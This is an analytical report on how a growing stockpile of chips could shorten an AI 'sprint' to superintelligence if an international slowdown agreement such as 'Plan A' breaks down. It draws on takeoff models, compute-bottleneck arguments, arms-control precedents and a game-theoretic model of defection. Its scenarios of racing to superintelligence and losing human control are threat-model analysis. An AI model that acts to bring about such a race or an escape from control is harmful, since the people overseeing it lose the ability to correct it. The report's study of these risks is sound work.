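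A smaller build-up would shorten the sprint less. If compute grew at roughly the present rate, the stock in 2033 would be about 16 times that of 2030. With λ at 0.7, the speed factor would be about 7, so a sprint that would have taken a year in 2030 would take 52 days. Governments would have weeks to react, rather than the days a larger build-up would leave them.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, a company that starts twice as fast goes through the whole explosion twice as fast, so the speed factor also applies to their probabilities. With a speed factor of 25, the roughly 60% chance of three years' progress in a year becomes the same chance of that progress in about 15 days. The chance of ten years' progress in those 15 days is about 20%.

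### Reasons the speed factor could be higher

Davidson and Houlden themselves use a slightly different equation to estimate the initial speed-up from automation, in which λ reduces only the benefit of having more researchers in parallel, not the benefit of faster thinking or more experiments. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while thinking 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast.

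Under this second equation, a company that used ten times the compute to run ten times as many researchers and experiments would progress about 6.3 times as fast, instead of four times. If it could use the compute to make its researchers think faster instead of adding more of them, it would progress ten times as fast. A hundred times the compute would then make progress 100 times as fast, although extra chips can surely speed up a single model only so much.

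A defector could also use the extra compute to train a larger, more capable model and so get better AI researchers, whereas the reconstruction counts only ten times as many of the same quality. Davidson and Houlden's figures imply that doubling training compute makes each unit of running compute about 2.8 times as productive in research. If a defector had ten times the compute both for training and for running researchers and experiments, progress would be about 11 times as fast, even with λ at 0.6. As with the jump itself, this applies only to compute that the agreement had kept out of training.

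There is also some reason to think that r would be higher than in the 2025 paper. One of the corrections that lowered it accounts for researchers today getting ever bigger machines, which let them discover algorithms that only work, or only become worth trying, at a new scale. With fixed hardware, researchers would run out of such discoveries. But after years of growing compute and restricted training, a defector would have bigger machines than anyone had been free to use to develop the most capable AI. The defector might find some easy gains at that scale, and progress would then accelerate more strongly than the median estimate suggests.

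### The AI Futures Project's takeoff model

The AI Futures Project described a more elaborate model of its own in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), seven months before Plan A. The model divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of an AI company's coding. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researcher in research taste. The third, the intelligence explosion, begins when human researchers are no longer needed and leads to superintelligence, defined as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

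Davidson and Houlden look mainly at how efficiently software uses compute, while the AI Futures Project looks at how fast research taste improves, which makes it more cautious about acceleration. In 38% of its simulations, better taste alone, without more compute or better coding, makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

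Unlike Davidson and Houlden, the project lets compute grow during the explosion. In some of its simulations, AI goes from matching the best human AI researchers to superintelligence within months. In others, the explosion stalls, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company has obtained more compute. A large overhang would supply that compute at once. A speed factor makes little sense in such cases, because the extra chips determine whether the explosion reaches superintelligence at all.

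The model also provides a check on the fivefold estimate. Its default exponents are 0.65 for experiment compute and about 0.5 for coding labour, so ten times as much of both would let a company do 3.2 to 4.5 times as much experimental work. Larger models would also have better taste in choosing experiments, which could plausibly bring the total to five or more. This is again a reconstruction, but it suggests the estimate fits the project's other assumptions.

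Neither model is strong evidence. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo considers the project's model the best available for an intelligence explosion, but trusts it less on the speed of the explosion than on the date when AI will automate coding. That date is also very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says the project's model has 33 parameters and warns that changing just one of them can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

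In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that part of him expected an extremely fast takeoff if AI took longer to arrive, because vast amounts of compute would have accumulated by then. He added that the first methods to reach the relevant level would probably use compute inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for improvement. He was writing about slow progress in general, but his reasoning applies equally if an agreement delays superintelligence.

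### What the year and the compute stand for

Davidson's calculation uses the example of an explosion that would have lasted one year without an agreement, which both models suggest is on the fast side. The *Takeoff Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, had a median of about 13 months from full automation of coding to superintelligence. The project has since replaced that forecast, and its newer model gives a 38% chance that the transition would be at least as fast. Davidson and Houlden put the chance at roughly 20%.

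Eli Lifland, who worked on both of the project's forecasts, also considers factors outside the model, such as the automation of chip production. Overall, he estimates a 30% chance that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. These figures cover the second and third stages, whereas a sprint from the level of top experts would skip most or all of the second. Still, that sprint could plausibly take three years without extra compute. A hundredfold increase in compute would shorten it to about 44 days, and a ten-thousandfold increase to less than two days.

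The ten-thousandfold increase in compute is for the whole world, and no single country would control all of it. American compute would grow 4,400-fold by 2040, which gives a speed factor of about 350 and shortens a one-year stretch to 25 hours. China would start from far less, but by 2040 it would have about 2,500 times as much compute as the United States had in 2030. If its software were equally good, which is likely because the plan has algorithms published openly, China could complete the same stretch in about a day and a half.

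A government could shorten these times by pooling chips, because in an ordinary race each leading company has only part of its country's compute. Suppose the leading company would have had a quarter of all American chips in 2030, and the government takes over every data centre when the deal fails. Relative to the race, the sprint then starts with four times as much compute as national growth alone would provide, and it runs about 2.6 times as fast. But a country might keep many chips at work in the economy or be unable to convert them immediately. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project grants that a defector could quickly redirect the extra compute if the regulations broke down.

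All these calculations assume that the equations still hold at speeds far beyond those in the data. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled about every three months, by their measure. Full automation with their median speed-up of 8 would cut this to 11 days. The first doubling would take 11 hours with a hundred times the compute and 26 minutes with ten thousand times. As one reader of Forethought's critique objected, an experiment that needs a week to produce a result still needs a week, however many chips are available.

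## What could keep a sprint from being that short

A sprint could take as little as two weeks or half a day only if more chips would speed up every part of AI research, which sceptics doubt. Research may depend on something that automated researchers can't supply, and some steps may take the same time however many chips a developer owns.

### The compute bottleneck

Testing ideas for better AI takes compute. If a company with a fixed number of chips gained a billion brilliant automated researchers, most of them might have to wait their turn to run experiments. Epoch AI has argued that this shortage of compute would soon stop an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

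In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examined the argument with the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which economists use to relate output to labour and machinery:

Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is cognitive labour. All three equal 1 today. Davidson sets α, the weight of compute, at 0.5 so that both inputs count equally.

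The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is 0, more labour always helps, as in the growth model that Davidson and Houlden used. When ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, and each is of little use without enough of the other. As L then grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the formula reduces to:

Highest possible Y = 0.5^(1/ρ) · K

With today's compute (K = 1) and a ρ of −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could go no faster than 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's speed. With a ρ of −0.4, the ceiling is only about 6 times today's speed.

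Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it based its case for a low ceiling on the rest of the economy, where complementary inputs are common. One study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4, and Epoch AI argued that this much complementarity would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought reports that economists' other estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

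Davidson thinks these numbers are weak evidence about AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an explosion would multiply cognitive labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best one instead of its median one. Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Automated researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks.

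Davidson's other main reply is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and those experiments need to grow as the models do. Davidson points out that over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a leading company that bought more compute every year could have kept running the same number of these experiments.

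Davidson also finds a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, shrink them and stop unpromising ones early. He formed this judgement in talks with AI researchers, and nobody has tested it. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. With a thousand times today's cognitive labour, the formula gives 10 times today's speed if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if it is 0. With a hundred thousand times the labour, it gives 20 and 316 times. A bottleneck of this strength would therefore matter mostly in the later stages. Overall, Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

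### How a build-up of chips raises the ceiling

Epoch AI and Davidson were arguing about a world with fixed compute. After a slowdown like Plan A's, compute would have grown a great deal, and the ceiling in the formula rises in proportion to K.

| ρ | Ceiling with today's compute | Ceiling with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 200 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 570 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 3,200 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 102,400 |

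The figures in the right-hand column are too high if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hundredfold increase in the number of parallel researchers would raise the ceiling only 25-fold.

Even so, the limit on the speed of progress makes a large difference. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate the distance from full automation to superintelligence at ten orders of magnitude of effective compute, which equals about 20 years of software progress at recent rates. If progress could never exceed six times today's speed, covering that distance would take at least three and a half years, and longer as discoveries became harder, which few people would call an explosion. If the limit were 25 times as high, the minimum would fall to about 52 days.

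As in the growth model, an explosion would still slow down with extra chips, and the bottleneck would set in at the same level of software as without them. But a process that would have taken several years to fade would take only weeks, and could reach superintelligence before it ended. An overhang could therefore produce a burst of progress that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented, which gives people who expect compute to be the main bottleneck the most reason to worry about a stockpile.

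### Estimates from AI research itself

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well compute and labour replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. The strength of that response gives the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, and there is no ceiling when σ is above 1.

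One study first estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. When it assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the estimate fell to about zero. At that value, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of these experiments grows too.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, just low enough to imply a ceiling, when they calculated the price of compute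 differently.

If large experiments are essential, a defector would have to choose between running more experiments and running larger ones. With a hundred times the compute, it could run a hundred times as many experiments on models of the same size, or the same number of experiments on models trained with a hundred times the compute. The highest speed factors assume that a defector can have both larger models and more experiments.

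Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studied another possible bottleneck, the speed at which AI labour replaces human labour. An explosion with fixed compute then requires AI to learn new research tasks quickly and to become more efficient quickly. If AI learns new tasks too slowly, the work still done by people limits the pace of research. If its efficiency improves too slowly, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks and the automated workforce stops growing.

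Tadepalli expresses each rate of progress as a ratio that must exceed 1 for an explosion to happen. The central estimate is 3.45 for learning new tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, and the 95% range for each includes values below 1. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development. Estimates of efficiency progress differ tenfold between sources, and no explosion happened in the fifth of simulations where efficiency progress was slowest.

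The simulations leave out the compute needed for experiments and training, so they don't test Epoch AI's objection. The equations do indicate when a stockpile of chips would help. In 37% of the simulations, the only obstacle was slow efficiency gains, which a stockpile could partly offset by running more automated researchers. In another 14%, AI learned new tasks too slowly, and more chips would not remove the need for people. Under Plan A, that second obstacle would slow a sprint only in the early years, because AI could do every research task from the mid-2030s.

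### Steps that take a fixed time

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how much steps of fixed length, such as a week-long experiment, limit the benefit of extra chips. Suppose a share s of the work can't be shortened and the rest becomes k times as fast:

New duration = old duration × [s + (1 − s)/k]

The table applies this to a period that would have taken one year, using the speed factors for 100-fold and 10,000-fold increases in compute.

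| Share that can't be shortened | With a 25-fold speed-up | With a 625-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 37 days |
| 30% | 120 days | 110 days |

If 10% of the year's work takes a fixed time, a sprint in 2040 would be only about two weeks shorter than one in 2033, despite the hundredfold difference in compute. The one-day estimate is much more fragile than the two-week one, because it fails if even 1% of the work takes a fixed time.

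Nobody has measured this share, and it would not stay constant. Researchers who knew that an experiment took a month would look for a quicker substitute, or run many versions at once so that they needed only one round. The speed factors already allow for some waiting, which is part of the reason λ, the exponent behind them, is below 1. But under these factors, the sprint's length would shrink towards zero as compute grows, while Amdahl's law sets a minimum.

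Long training runs are the clearest candidate for a fixed step. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), says in *gw's Shortform* that outsiders usually estimate three to four months for a company's biggest runs. More chips can shorten a run of a given size, but only up to a point, because each update to the model builds on the one before. If a developer uses a hundred times the chips to train with a hundred times the compute, the run takes as long as before. A single run of three to four months would take longer than the entire 15-day sprint.

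A very short sprint would therefore have to rely on smaller runs, or on improvements that need no new pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure the result by the model's loss, which falls as its predictions improve. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

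Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found a similar pattern in models that anyone can download. Among those with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. It is uncertain whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a defector could make a good deal of progress between big pretraining runs, though reinforcement learning also takes time.

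Physical tests would slow AI research less than many other subjects, because most AI research happens inside computers. But superintelligence in the full sense includes skill in subjects such as chemistry, where an AI can gain some experience only by waiting for real events. Millions of copies of an AI could gather that experience in parallel, but they couldn't make a month-long trial end sooner. A defector might therefore first get AI that far surpasses people at AI research but is still learning other subjects.

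### Turning chips over to research

After a long build-up, a defector's stockpiled chips would already be installed and supplied with power, so the defector would avoid the delays of an ordinary expansion. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory from scratch takes four to five years.

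Most of the chips would be busy with other work, however. Chips running AI workers could quickly switch to running AI researchers. Large training runs are harder to set up because they need many chips with very fast connections between them, and data centres built to serve customers may lack those connections. Operators would also have to distribute new software, find faults and decide which services to cut off. By 2040 in Plan A, most of the economy would depend on those services.

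Delays of a few days matter only for the shortest estimates. If the switch took three days and no useful research happened in the meantime, the 14-hour sprint would take about three and a half days, and the 15-day sprint would take 18 days. A defector could also prepare in secret and switch over a few data centres first.

### Whether language models can learn fast enough

One commenter on Forethought's critique of Plan A doubts that present language models are close to an intelligence explosion. The commenter argues that models can use notes they are given but don't gain deep skills from them, just as a model can't become good at chess by reading advice about it. Deep skills require reinforcement learning, and its results usually arrive with the next model. A model that produces ideas a hundred times as fast as a person would still have to wait for retraining whenever a problem required a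 skill it lacked. By Amdahl's law, that wait would cancel most of its speed advantage.

Another commenter replied that language models may already know enough to design a successor without this weakness, or to build software around themselves that makes up for it. A long slowdown would give them years to try. If someone published a method for learning on the job, the Consortium might ban it. The method would then be one more technique that a defector could adopt at once.

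The first commenter doesn't find the chips reassuring either. In this commenter's view, the language model business is paying for an enormous stock of compute that a different kind of AI, invented at some unpredictable time, could use. The danger would then depend much more on the chips than on the models running on them when an agreement fails.

### The speed-up of 2026

Companies now publish data on how fast AI improves when AI does part of the research. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, even though the company's training compute grew no faster than before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of the bottleneck, that extra research labour barely helps without extra compute. The finding therefore counts against Whitfill and Wu's estimate of zero.

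It does not count against a ceiling of several times today's speed, as Davidson also says. The CES formula shows why. Doubling the pace of progress takes 4 times the cognitive labour if ρ is 0, and 5.2 times if ρ is −0.4. Nobody can measure the work of AI agents precisely enough to distinguish 4 from 5.2, yet a ρ of 0 implies no ceiling, while a ρ of −0.4 implies a ceiling of about 6 times today's speed. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

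The doubling may also have another cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both companies could have had the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's coming later. If so, the doubling is weak evidence of what automated researchers can do.

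On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use them in shared safety standards. From these losses, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

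In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) interprets the record as a sign that pretraining still has room to improve. If it had stopped improving, much of the stockpiled compute would have been useless for training better models. Pachocki thinks it is conceivable that many further advances in pretraining will come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

But a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss does not mean that AI research sped up sevenfold. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable through later stages of training. That slow period makes the recent one look more dramatic. OpenAI also tested on only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve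 is partly an artefact. Broader indices of capability show no matching break, which METR acknowledged in a note of 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

No one can infer the distance to superintelligence from the loss curve either. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that Pachocki's post concedes that the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

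gw offers the explanation most relevant to a sprint, which is that the sudden drop may reflect an overhang. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and it kept adding chips. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of research and the spare compute in quick succession. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to be certain of it.

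If gw's account is correct, unused chips and unused methods can produce a sharp jump within one company. But gw estimates that five or six months passed between the first of the new models and GPT-6.2 Astra, about as long as one or two large training runs would take. OpenAI's spare compute was tiny compared with a hundredfold build-up, and people still directed much of the work. A defector with automated researchers could move faster, but to finish in two weeks it would have to find a way around those months of training.

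## How slowdown agreements break down and why parties might rush

An agreement like Plan A would have to last about ten years, and the AI Futures Project itself thinks the odds of that are roughly even.

### Ways an agreement can fail

A government can leave a slowdown agreement openly. Arms control treaties usually let a member withdraw after giving notice. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences and required six months' notice of withdrawal. Chatham House's *The US and Russia* dates the decline of nuclear arms control between the two countries from that decision. If a slowdown agreement had the same notice period, both sides would have six months to prepare for a sprint that might take two weeks.

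An agreement can also weaken while it is still formally in effect. According to Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026), the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties over the past 20 years, and have let others expire. A slowdown agreement could erode in a similar way, because governments would have to keep deciding how fast to raise the capability ceiling, which algorithms to ban and which sites inspectors may enter, and they could weaken the terms a little each time. Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of the debate, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that AI development has already rushed past many of what people used to consider obvious warning signs.

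New leaders may not want to keep an agreement their predecessors signed. An American president who took office in January 2029 could serve until January 2037 at most, so a deal meant to last until 2040 needs the support of at least two presidents. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that Congress controls the money, courts could rule on the property rights of data centre owners, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman would start with narrower obligations, backed by domestic laws that can survive a change of leader.

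A crisis over another issue can end cooperation even if both sides still support the agreement. For the United States and China, the obvious candidate is Taiwan, which also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

Finally, one side may catch the other cheating, or merely suspect it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and set up a commission to deal with disputes. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's commission proved ineffective in dealing with such concerns, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Future formats of nuclear arms control*, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Many agreements provide even less oversight. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons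 they regulate have none. Plan A's inspections would be much stricter, but inspectors would also have much more to monitor.

### How likely the AI Futures Project thinks a breakdown is

In a supplement to Plan A on how deals decline, the AI Futures Project estimates a chance of about 50% that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years. Friedman gives a more exact figure of 48%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, estimates 35 to 40% for the first five years, with a large margin of error, and thinks collapse and serious weakening are about equally likely. If that also holds over ten years, the chance of outright collapse is about 25%. A collapse would lift the limits on every chip at once, while a weakened deal might lift them on only some chips or leave inspectors unable to tell what the chips are doing.

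Another member of the project estimates a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other parties to respond. This member thinks a covert project would lead to slightly worse outcomes than a decline of the deal, but considers decline the bigger risk because it is much more likely. The two percentages can't be added, since the discovery of a covert project is one way a deal might collapse.

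These figures are all judgements, but they strongly influenced the plan. Its main rival, which the project calls Plan S, would halt the development of more capable AI for some years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project's view that even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another dangerous race. Lifland argues that if a deal failed after three years, Plan A would at least have produced a lot of safety research using better AI. He also guesses that Plan S would be more likely to fail, because better AI could help stabilise a deal. One critic replied that more capable AI might weaken a deal, because governments would have gone past a natural stopping point. The three years of research would also come with about a hundred times as much compute.

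### Early and late breakdowns

The date of a breakdown matters almost as much as its probability. Suppose the risk is the same every year and adds up to 50% over ten years. If h is the yearly risk, then:

(1 − h)^10 = 0.5

This gives an h of about 6.7%. The chance of a breakdown is then about 19% in the first three years and about 31% in the following seven, when the overhang is far larger.

Lifland's estimate for the first five years suggests the risk is higher at the start. Combining the middle of his range, 37.5%, with the 48% figure for ten years gives a yearly risk of about 9% in the first five years and 3.6% in the next five. The table compares the two assumptions, using the earlier example of a sprint that would have taken a year in 2030.

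| Period | Chance of breakdown, constant risk | Chance of breakdown, higher early risk | Growth in compute by the end | Length of sprint by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 to 2032 | 19% | 25% | 100-fold | 15 days |
| 2033 to 2039 | 31% | 23% | 10,000-fold | 14 hours |

Even with the higher early risk, almost half of the breakdowns happen after compute has grown a hundredfold. In many of these, the agreement would weaken, and a full sprint might never start.

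*Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that AI will become much better at enforcing agreements, which is a reason to expect the yearly risk to fall. In its scenario, reliable lie detectors for people exist by 2037, so a leader who wanted to cheat would need an excuse for refusing the test. The review gives about a 70% chance that lie detection will work in time. But the reward for a successful sprint would come sooner each year as more chips were built.

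### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They relied on each other's public promises, without a treaty or inspections. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and within days it exploded the first bomb. It exploded dozens more in about two months, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest explosion people have ever set off.

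Weapons designers kept working during the nuclear test moratorium, so each side had ideas it had not been able to test, similar to an algorithmic overhang. The Soviet Union tested its ideas very quickly once the moratorium ended because it had prepared while the moratorium was still in force. The United States held an underground test two weeks after the first Soviet test, but needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric testing. President Kennedy said afterwards that the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

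The slow American response did little lasting harm. Both countries already had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and new tests improved those weapons without giving either side a decisive lead. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. An AI sprint might not allow a similar recovery, because a sprint that took 15 days would be ending in about the time the United States took to respond with its first underground test.

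### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The main measure of success was breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which rose from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, little more than two years after the limits took effect. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them step by step. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that breakout time had fallen to about 12 days.

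*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) observes that the American withdrawal undermined the Iran nuclear deal. Better inspections could not have prevented the withdrawal, because inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The case supports Friedman's main objection to Plan A, that monitoring can reveal a breach but can't give a government a reason to stay in an agreement when its leaders or the balance of power change.

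Iran also had something like an overhang. It had moved thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into storage under inspection, and its engineers still knew how to build better ones. Its breakout time fell about thirtyfold, from a year to 12 days, which is close to the 25-fold speed-up in the AI example for 2033. But this took Iran almost four years and happened mostly in open breach of the limits, whereas under Plan A the time needed for a sprint would shrink while everyone was obeying the rules.

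Breakout time also measures only how long it takes to produce the uranium for a weapon, and building a usable weapon would have taken longer. Other governments had years to consider what to do about Iran's programme, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. If an AI agreement collapsed late in the 2030s, governments might have a day to decide how to respond.

### New START

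New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 amid the conflict over Ukraine, but said it would still respect the limits. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 with no replacement ready, although its final expiry date had been known for five years. Two months earlier, the Hoover Institution (2025) had described the signals from Washington as mixed. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) warned that the two countries might now increase their deployed strategic weapons for the first time in more than 35 years.

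New START comes closest to Plan A in what it allowed its members to keep. It limited the warheads on missiles and bombers but not those in storage, so both countries have large reserves and many missiles that could carry more warheads. Loading bombers might take days or weeks, while refitting missiles would take months or years. Neither side would gain much by rushing, since each can already destroy the other. Extra warheads also don't speed up the production of more, whereas extra AI researchers would speed up the next advance in AI.

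These cases are compatible with the 50% estimate but can't confirm it. The test moratorium and the Iran deal failed within three years. New START lasted 12 years before its suspension, and the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30. Two early failures out of five is close to half, but all five are well-known agreements that ended. A proper base rate would also count agreements still in force, such as the 1963 test ban.

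The agreements' legal form may better explain how long they lasted. The US Senate had approved all three of the longer-lived treaties, but neither the moratorium nor the Iran deal. The Deep Cuts Commission considers legally binding treaties the most stable form of arms control because they are harder to leave. A slowdown agreement that a president made without the Senate would be quicker to conclude, but probably easier for the next president to abandon.

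### The temptation to move first

A government might break an agreement it would prefer to keep. According to Forethought, if a secret sprint could produce superintelligence within a week, anyone who fears that a rival will attempt one is tempted to go first. A simple game shows how strong that fear must be for a government to break the agreement.

Suppose two countries each have enough chips for a sprint, and each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to keep to the agreement or sprint. The illustrative scores below rate the outcomes from one country's point of view.

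| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| The country finishes a sprint first and controls the result | 100 |
| The agreement holds | 80 |
| One side sprints, but the other stops it in time | 50 |
| The rival finishes a sprint first and controls the result | 20 |
| Humans lose control of the AI, whoever built it | 0 |

Suppose also that any completed sprint has a 30% chance of ending in loss of control, and that sprints are too short for anyone to stop. A country that sprints alone can expect 70 points (70% of 100). If it keeps to the agreement while its rival sprints, it can expect 14 (70% of 20). If both sprint, each has an equal chance of finishing first, and each can expect 42.

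Let q be the probability, in the country's own judgement, that its rival will sprint. Its expected scores are:

Keep to the agreement: 80(1 − q) + 14q

Sprint: 70(1 − q) + 42q

A country does better to keep to the agreement if q, the chance that its rival will also keep to it, is above about 26%, and otherwise does better to sprint. Both countries would still prefer the agreement, which is worth 80 points, to a race, which is worth 42.

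A longer sprint gives the other side a chance to stop it. If that chance is 50%, sprinting alone is worth 60 points instead of 70, and facing a rival's sprint is worth 32 instead of 14. A country would then do better by sprinting only if it were at least 67% sure that its rival was about to sprint. If the chance of stopping a sprint were 90%, a country would do better to try to stop its rival than to race it, even if it were certain that the rival would sprint.

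The next table gives the level of suspicion above which sprinting pays, for different risks of losing control.

| Chance of stopping a lone sprint | 10% risk of losing control | 30% risk | 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | never | never |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | never |
| 10% | 0% | 33% | 77% |
| None | 0% | 26% | 71% |

At 0%, a country would sprint even if it trusted its rival completely. The exact percentages depend on the invented scores, but in every column, a country needs less suspicion of its rival to start sprinting as a sprint becomes harder to stop.

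Growing compute would make a sprint harder to stop even if neither country's intentions changed. A government that took ten days to notice a sprint, agree on a response and carry it out could stop a year-long sprint and might barely stop a 15-day one, but could not stop a 14-hour one. Even before compute grows, a sprint may take less than a year. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* cites the project's figure of only two months between top-expert AI and superintelligence on its default path, without a deal. A 25-fold speed-up would shorten that to about two and a half days.

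Suspicion can also reinforce itself. A country whose rival seems nervous has to consider that the rival may sprint out of fear, and any precautions it takes will make the rival more nervous. During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A false alarm that raised suspicion from 10% to 30% would not start a race if the threshold for sprinting were 67%, but it could if the threshold were 26%.

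More countries and companies would be able to sprint as compute and published algorithms spread. If each rival independently has a 5% chance of sprinting, the chance that at least one will sprint is 5% with one rival and about 26% with six. A country could therefore reach its own threshold for sprinting without strongly suspecting any one rival.

Under Plan A, the balance of power would also shift during the agreement, because the United States' share of the world's compute would fall by more than half. According to *Freeing Thucydides*, as quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, such shifts are dangerous because a rising state can't guarantee how it will act once it is stronger, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. American leaders who expected China to break the deal in 2039 might want to break it in 2034, when the United States would have a larger lead.

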